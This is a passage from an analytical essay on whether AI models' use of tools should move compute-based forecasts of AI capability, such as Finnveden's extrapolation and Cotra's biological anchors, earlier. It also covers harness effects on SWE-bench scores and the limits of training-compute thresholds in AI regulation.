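Finnveden checked the forecast against Google's PaLM in *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”* (2022). PaLM's average score was right on the trend, though Finnveden had expected two years of better training methods to put it above. In 2023, Finnveden added GPT-4, though results were available for only four of the original tests. Its average was also on the trend, and it almost saturated the four tests with only about 65 times as much compute as GPT-3.

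Tools explain none of this, because the models answered from a prompt with a few examples and had no search engine or interpreter. A correction to the scaling laws did change the forecast. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind used a model called Chinchilla to show that developers had been training overly large models on too little text. With a better balance, the same compute gives a lower loss, so Finnveden's curves reach any given score sooner.

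The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. That is 3.2 orders of magnitude more than GPT-3, well short of five. But models are now evaluated on much harder tests, and most of their progress on questions with short answers does not depend on tools. On Humanity's Last Exam, for example, tools added only about 4 points to Claude Fable 5.1's score.

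Tools matter far more for work such as repairing software, where a model has to read files and run tests. Models have not been scored without tools on most of this work, so nobody can say what share of the progress comes from tools.

### A forecast based on the human brain

Ajeya Cotra's draft report on "biological anchors", also from 2020, asked when developers could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. As Epoch AI explains, it treats compute as the main bottleneck. Cotra based several of the estimates on the size of the human brain:

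1. Estimate how much computation the brain does, about 10¹⁵ operations per second.
2. Add an order of magnitude, because artificial networks may be less efficient. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives the result as 10¹⁶.
3. Convert this into a number of parameters, using the ratio found in existing networks.
4. Estimate how many training examples a network of that size needs, and how much data each example takes.

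The last step depends on the horizon, which is how long it takes to tell whether a change to the AI model has improved it or made it worse. This is almost immediate for predicting a word but may take years for a business plan. CeSIA lists the resulting estimates as about 10³² operations for short horizons, 10³⁴ for medium ones and 10³⁷ for long ones. Cotra told the podcast AXRP (2021) that the forecasting model's full range of estimates spans about 22 orders of magnitude.

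Tools could change the third step if a model that looks up facts and runs programs needs fewer parameters than the brain comparison suggests. The effect on the forecast would be large, because smaller models also need less data. In the original version, the data needed grew roughly as the 0.8 power of the number of parameters, so compute grew as the 1.8 power. A model ten times smaller would then need about 63 times less compute, and a cognitive core a thousand times smaller would need about 250,000 times less.

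The evidence so far doesn't support anything close to that. Jin and colleagues could remove at most 70% of the weights without much loss of accuracy. By this formula, removing that many would reduce the compute only about ninefold, and they had to train the full model before they could prune it.

There is also a good reason not to adjust the brain estimate at all, since people who do difficult jobs already use calculators, libraries and computers. If a brain needs 10¹⁵ operations per second to do such a job with those tools, a model of comparable ability would need the tools too, and reducing its estimated size because it has them would count their help twice. An adjustment makes sense only if models can hand over more of their work to tools than people can.

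Tools that check work might also shorten the horizon. A programmer's tests can show within seconds whether a function works, before the whole project succeeds or fails. In Cotra's framework, moving a task from a medium to a short horizon cuts the estimated training compute by two orders of magnitude. But long horizons in the framework apply mainly to work that can't be checked quickly.

### What the forecast got wrong

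Cotra's forecast centred on the 2050s, which now looks much too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published in February 2026, attributes this to a low estimate of algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that get more out of the same compute. Cotra assumed an improvement of about 30% a year, based mainly on one study of image recognition, but the actual figure was about 200%.

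Developers' real computing power also grew somewhat faster than Cotra expected. Together with faster algorithmic progress, this put growth in effective compute (compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods) at 10.7 times a year instead of 3.6. Algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of the difference on a logarithmic scale. When the forecaster John Crox put similar figures into Tom Davidson's later model, which builds on Cotra's, its estimate moved from the 2040s to about 2030.

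Astral Codex Ten does not list tools among the causes of the forecast's error. The estimate of algorithmic progress covers many kinds of improvement, and nobody has separated out any contribution from tools. The forecast underestimated algorithmic progress by about 0.36 orders of magnitude a year, or 2.2 over six years. That total is larger than a typical tool gain, since a tool equivalent to 20 times the training compute adds 1.3 orders of magnitude once.

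The Chinchilla result also changed this forecast. Cotra's method fixes the number of parameters, and the new scaling laws require more text for each one. When Finnveden reran the calculation for the brain-based estimates, the median compute needed rose by about 2.5 orders of magnitude. The same result can therefore shift forecasts from two reasonable methods, Cotra's and Finnveden's, in opposite directions, and each shift is larger than the effect of most tools.

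Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* reports a further weakness, found by a reader, David Schneider-Joseph. Cotra estimated how much less efficient AI would be than the brain partly by comparing other machines with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys. That comparison would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later, whatever AI researchers had discovered in between, and better tools would have changed it just as little.

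### Turning a gain into years

For forecasts that do leave tools out, the adjustment is simple. Suppose the work needs training compute C, developers now use C₀, and the amount they use grows by a factor of r each year. Then

years until the work is possible = log(C / C₀) / log r.

If a tool has a compute-equivalent gain of G, a model needs only C/G, and the date comes sooner by

log G / log r years.

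A fivefold gain, typical of the improvements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed, is 0.7 orders of magnitude, and a twentyfold gain is 1.3. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, with a range of 4 to 6.

| Yearly growth | Gain of 5 | Gain of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 1.8 years | 3.3 years |
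| 4 times | 1.2 years | 2.2 years |
| 5 times | 1.0 years | 1.9 years |
| 6 times | 0.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 10.7 times (effective compute) | 0.7 years | 1.3 years |

The last row applies to forecasts that also assume better algorithms. When progress is fast, developers would soon have reached the same level without the tool, so it saves them less time.

The first row shows what could happen if growth slows. Part of the growth in training compute has come from longer training runs, which Epoch AI expects to reach their most economical length, about nine months, around 2027. The leading developers have also been taking a growing share of the world's AI chips, which cannot continue indefinitely. Epoch AI says the growth of their computing power would then depend more on how many chips the world produces. The total computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing by only about 2.5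 times a year, and at that rate a 20-fold gain would equal more than three years of growth.

These figures are for a single improvement, which brings the date forward once and leaves the pace of progress unchanged. Tools that keep improving would bring it forward further. If the gain from tools grew by 50% a year, on top of fivefold annual growth in compute, a target six orders of magnitude away would arrive in 6.9 years instead of 8.6.

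Wishful thinking can easily influence the choice of G. In a discussion on Astral Codex Ten, one commenter suspected that social pressure had shaped Cotra's date, and that she would have offset a more accurate figure for algorithmic progress with changes elsewhere in her forecast. The blog's author doubted this, partly because only one suitable study of algorithmic progress existed at the time. Anyone adjusting for tools has far more choice, because published gains range from about 1 to more than 200.

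### The hardest skill sets the date

The formula also assumes that a tool helps with everything the work requires. Most jobs need several skills, and a model that lacks one of them cannot do the whole job. If skill i needs compute Cᵢ without tools and tools bring a gain of Gᵢ on it, then

compute needed for the job = the largest value of Cᵢ / Gᵢ.

Here is an invented example for an auditor:

| Skill | Compute needed without tools | Gain from tools | Compute needed with tools |
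|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating totals | 10²⁷ | 1,000 | 10²⁴ |
| Finding the relevant rules | 10²⁶ | 20 | 5 × 10²⁴ |
| Judging whether a client's explanation is credible | 10²⁸ | 1 | 10²⁸ |

The job needs 10²⁸ operations with or without tools, so a thousandfold gain on calculation doesn't change the date. A test that averaged the three skills would still show a large improvement.

Now suppose calculation had been the hardest skill, needing 10²⁹ operations. The calculator would reduce the requirement for the job only to 10²⁸, because judgement would then be the hardest skill. If compute grows fivefold a year, this brings the date forward by 1.4 years, rather than the 4.3 years expected from the thousandfold gain alone. A tool can reduce a job's requirement only to that of the next hardest skill.

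This matters particularly for Cotra's forecast. On Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky describes her method as estimating the cost of training a brain-sized model "to perform the hardest tasks humans do". Ready-made tools are least likely to exist for those tasks.

The limit is less strict in practice than in the formula. A company can give the hardest part to a person and automate the rest, so tools may bring economic effects sooner even if AI can't do the whole job any sooner. Tools can also make a difficult skill unnecessary, as when Lin and Xu's model used a program to check every case of its polygon problem. Forecasters can't always predict which skills people or programs will make unnecessary.

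Using tools is itself one of the required skills. Zhang, Yan and colleagues, in *Predicting Emergent Tool Use in LLMs Before It Emerges*, report that it tends to appear abruptly during training, so ordinary scaling laws forecast it poorly. They looked instead for tests on which models improve smoothly and whose early scores correlate with later skill at using tools. A weighted combination of these tests predicted which of several models would eventually use tools best. This helps a developer choose between training plans, but it doesn't predict the scale at which a model will become good enough for a job.

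### A forecast with weak and strong harnesses

Some forecasts start from models that already have tools. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) gives separate predictions for low and high elicitation. Elicitation means improving a model's harness, tools and prompts to get the best performance out of it.

Both forecasts used release dates to predict how highly people would rate future models in head-to-head comparisons, then used those ratings to predict test scores. The low-elicitation forecast used a simple harness with a command shell, a Python interpreter and a file editor. The high-elicitation forecast also drew on the best published results, whose harnesses often made several attempts or used prompts written for the test. At the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs, in the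 simple harness and 62.2% in the best public one.

Later results make it possible to check the forecast. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)* and Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) give scores in mini-SWE-agent, a simple harness. *SWE-bench Verified* from There's AI For That and *SWE-bench Verified* from Inside Job (2026) list the best reported scores.

| Prediction | Forecast | Result |
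|---|---|---|
| Score in a simple harness, January 2026 | 54% | 77.8% (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| Best score, January 2026 | 87% | 80.9% (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| 90% in a simple harness | January 2028 | By September 2026 (Claude Opus 5, 97.0%) |
| 90% with the best harness | March 2026 | April 2026 (Claude Mythos Preview, 93.9%) |

The high-elicitation forecast was close, but the low-elicitation forecast was far too pessimistic. Better tools cannot explain that error, because mini-SWE-agent gives a model little more than a command shell, which the forecast's simple harness also had. The models themselves had improved more than expected. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too conservative because they did not account for models trained to reason at length.

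They had also expected the best harnesses to lead the simple one by 33 points in January 2026, but the difference for Opus 4.5 was about 3. Models probably now do on their own much of what the special harnesses used to organise, such as writing tests and retrying after a failure. An adjustment for better harnesses that was right in early 2025 would therefore have been much too large a year later.

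The difference remains in some cases. Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compares models on a harder set of repairs, using either a bare command line or Codex, OpenAI's coding harness.

| Model | Command line only | Codex | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 4.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 12.4 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 14.7 |

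The smallest model gained the most and came within 3 points of the largest, as the replacement claim predicts. But OpenAI may have trained all three models to work in Codex. If so, the command-line scores understate what the small models can do. A more elaborate setup also does not always help. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% with only a command line, more than the 53.4% that Anthropic reported.

### Should forecasters move their dates?

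Many trends need no adjustment for tools because they are based on models that already use them. SWE-bench describes its simplest comparison as having "no tools", but the models in it can run any command in a shell, including Python programs. METR's time horizons also come from agents with tools. A forecaster who extends either trend and then subtracts two years for tools counts them twice, because the trend already includes the tools and their usual rate of improvement. Only an unusually large improvement in tools would justify an earlier date.

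In trends of this kind, a change of harness can also look like progress in the models. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the harness, test environments and token limits for its own SWE-bench runs, and scores rose significantly, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. Epoch AI now leaves the older results out of its main graph. Combining the two sets would have shown an apparent jump in ability even without a new model.

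The case for moving a forecast earlier is strongest when the forecast is based on scores without tools, as Finnveden's is, and the work consists mainly of calculation and looking things up. Moving the date one or two years earlier is then reasonable. Existing models may also be capable of more than current harnesses bring out, as OpenAI's ARC-AGI-3 result showed. Improvements like that can arrive within weeks, without a new training run.

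Tools could also bring dates forward by speeding up AI research. According to Globaia, METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI assistance accounted for roughly 80% of the speed-up in October. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. The AI systems that help researchers need tools to write code and run experiments, but they also need capable models, so the speed-up can't be attributed to tools alone.

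If such a speed-up lasted, it would matter more than a one-off gain. Doubling the pace would halve the time remaining, so a goal eight years away would arrive four years sooner, compared with about two years sooner for a one-off gain of 20. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, so it may not hold for other kinds of work, and METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible.

The case for leaving the forecast date unchanged is stronger for a job whose hardest part is judgement. Tools may make a model much better at the rest of the job long before it can do the whole job, and the models that eventually can will have tools anyway.

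### Rules based on training compute

Some governments use training compute to decide which models need extra oversight. The threshold in the EU's AI Act is 10²⁵ operations, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. Training compute is easy to measure and developers know it in advance, but it does not change when someone later gives the model better tools.

Suppose tools improve performance on some dangerous task as much as a 20-fold increase in training compute would. A model trained with 5 × 10²³ operations, not much more than GPT-3, could then do that task as well as a model at the 10²⁵ threshold could without tools. Keeping the threshold at 10²⁵ would miss the smaller model, but lowering it to 5 × 10²³ would also cover a great many harmless models, because the gain applies only to that task.

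Davidson and colleagues point out that improvements after training are also hard to police. Training a leading model is so expensive that few organisations can do it, and a regulator could in principle find those few by tracking large purchases of chips. Teaching a finished model to use a new tool takes so little compute that many more people could do it. One of their examples is an agent that used GPT-4 and laboratory equipment to plan and carry out chemical syntheses.

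They therefore recommend testing models for dangerous abilities with the best tools and harnesses available, and treating the result as a minimum, since later tools may raise it. They also propose a safety buffer, in which a developer starts protective measures before a model reaches the level considered dangerous. Anthropic's 2023 policy created such a buffer by counting a task as passed if the model succeeded even 10% of the time, and a danger threshold as reached if the model passed half the tasks.

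Converting the gain from tools into compute gives a rough size for the buffer. If a developer expects later tools to help with a dangerous task as much as a fivefold increase in compute would, protection should begin at the level a model reaches with a fifth of the compute, about a year earlier at the present rate of growth. Because of the hardest-skill limit, a tool that supplies the last missing skill could suddenly make a model dangerous, even if the same tool had added almost nothing to weaker models that lacked several skills.

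Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers could use a smaller buffer if they monitored how customers used a model and cut off risky uses. That works only while the developer controls access. Once people can download a model's weights, the developer can't withdraw them when a better tool appears, so the buffer has to allow for every improvement that others might make later.
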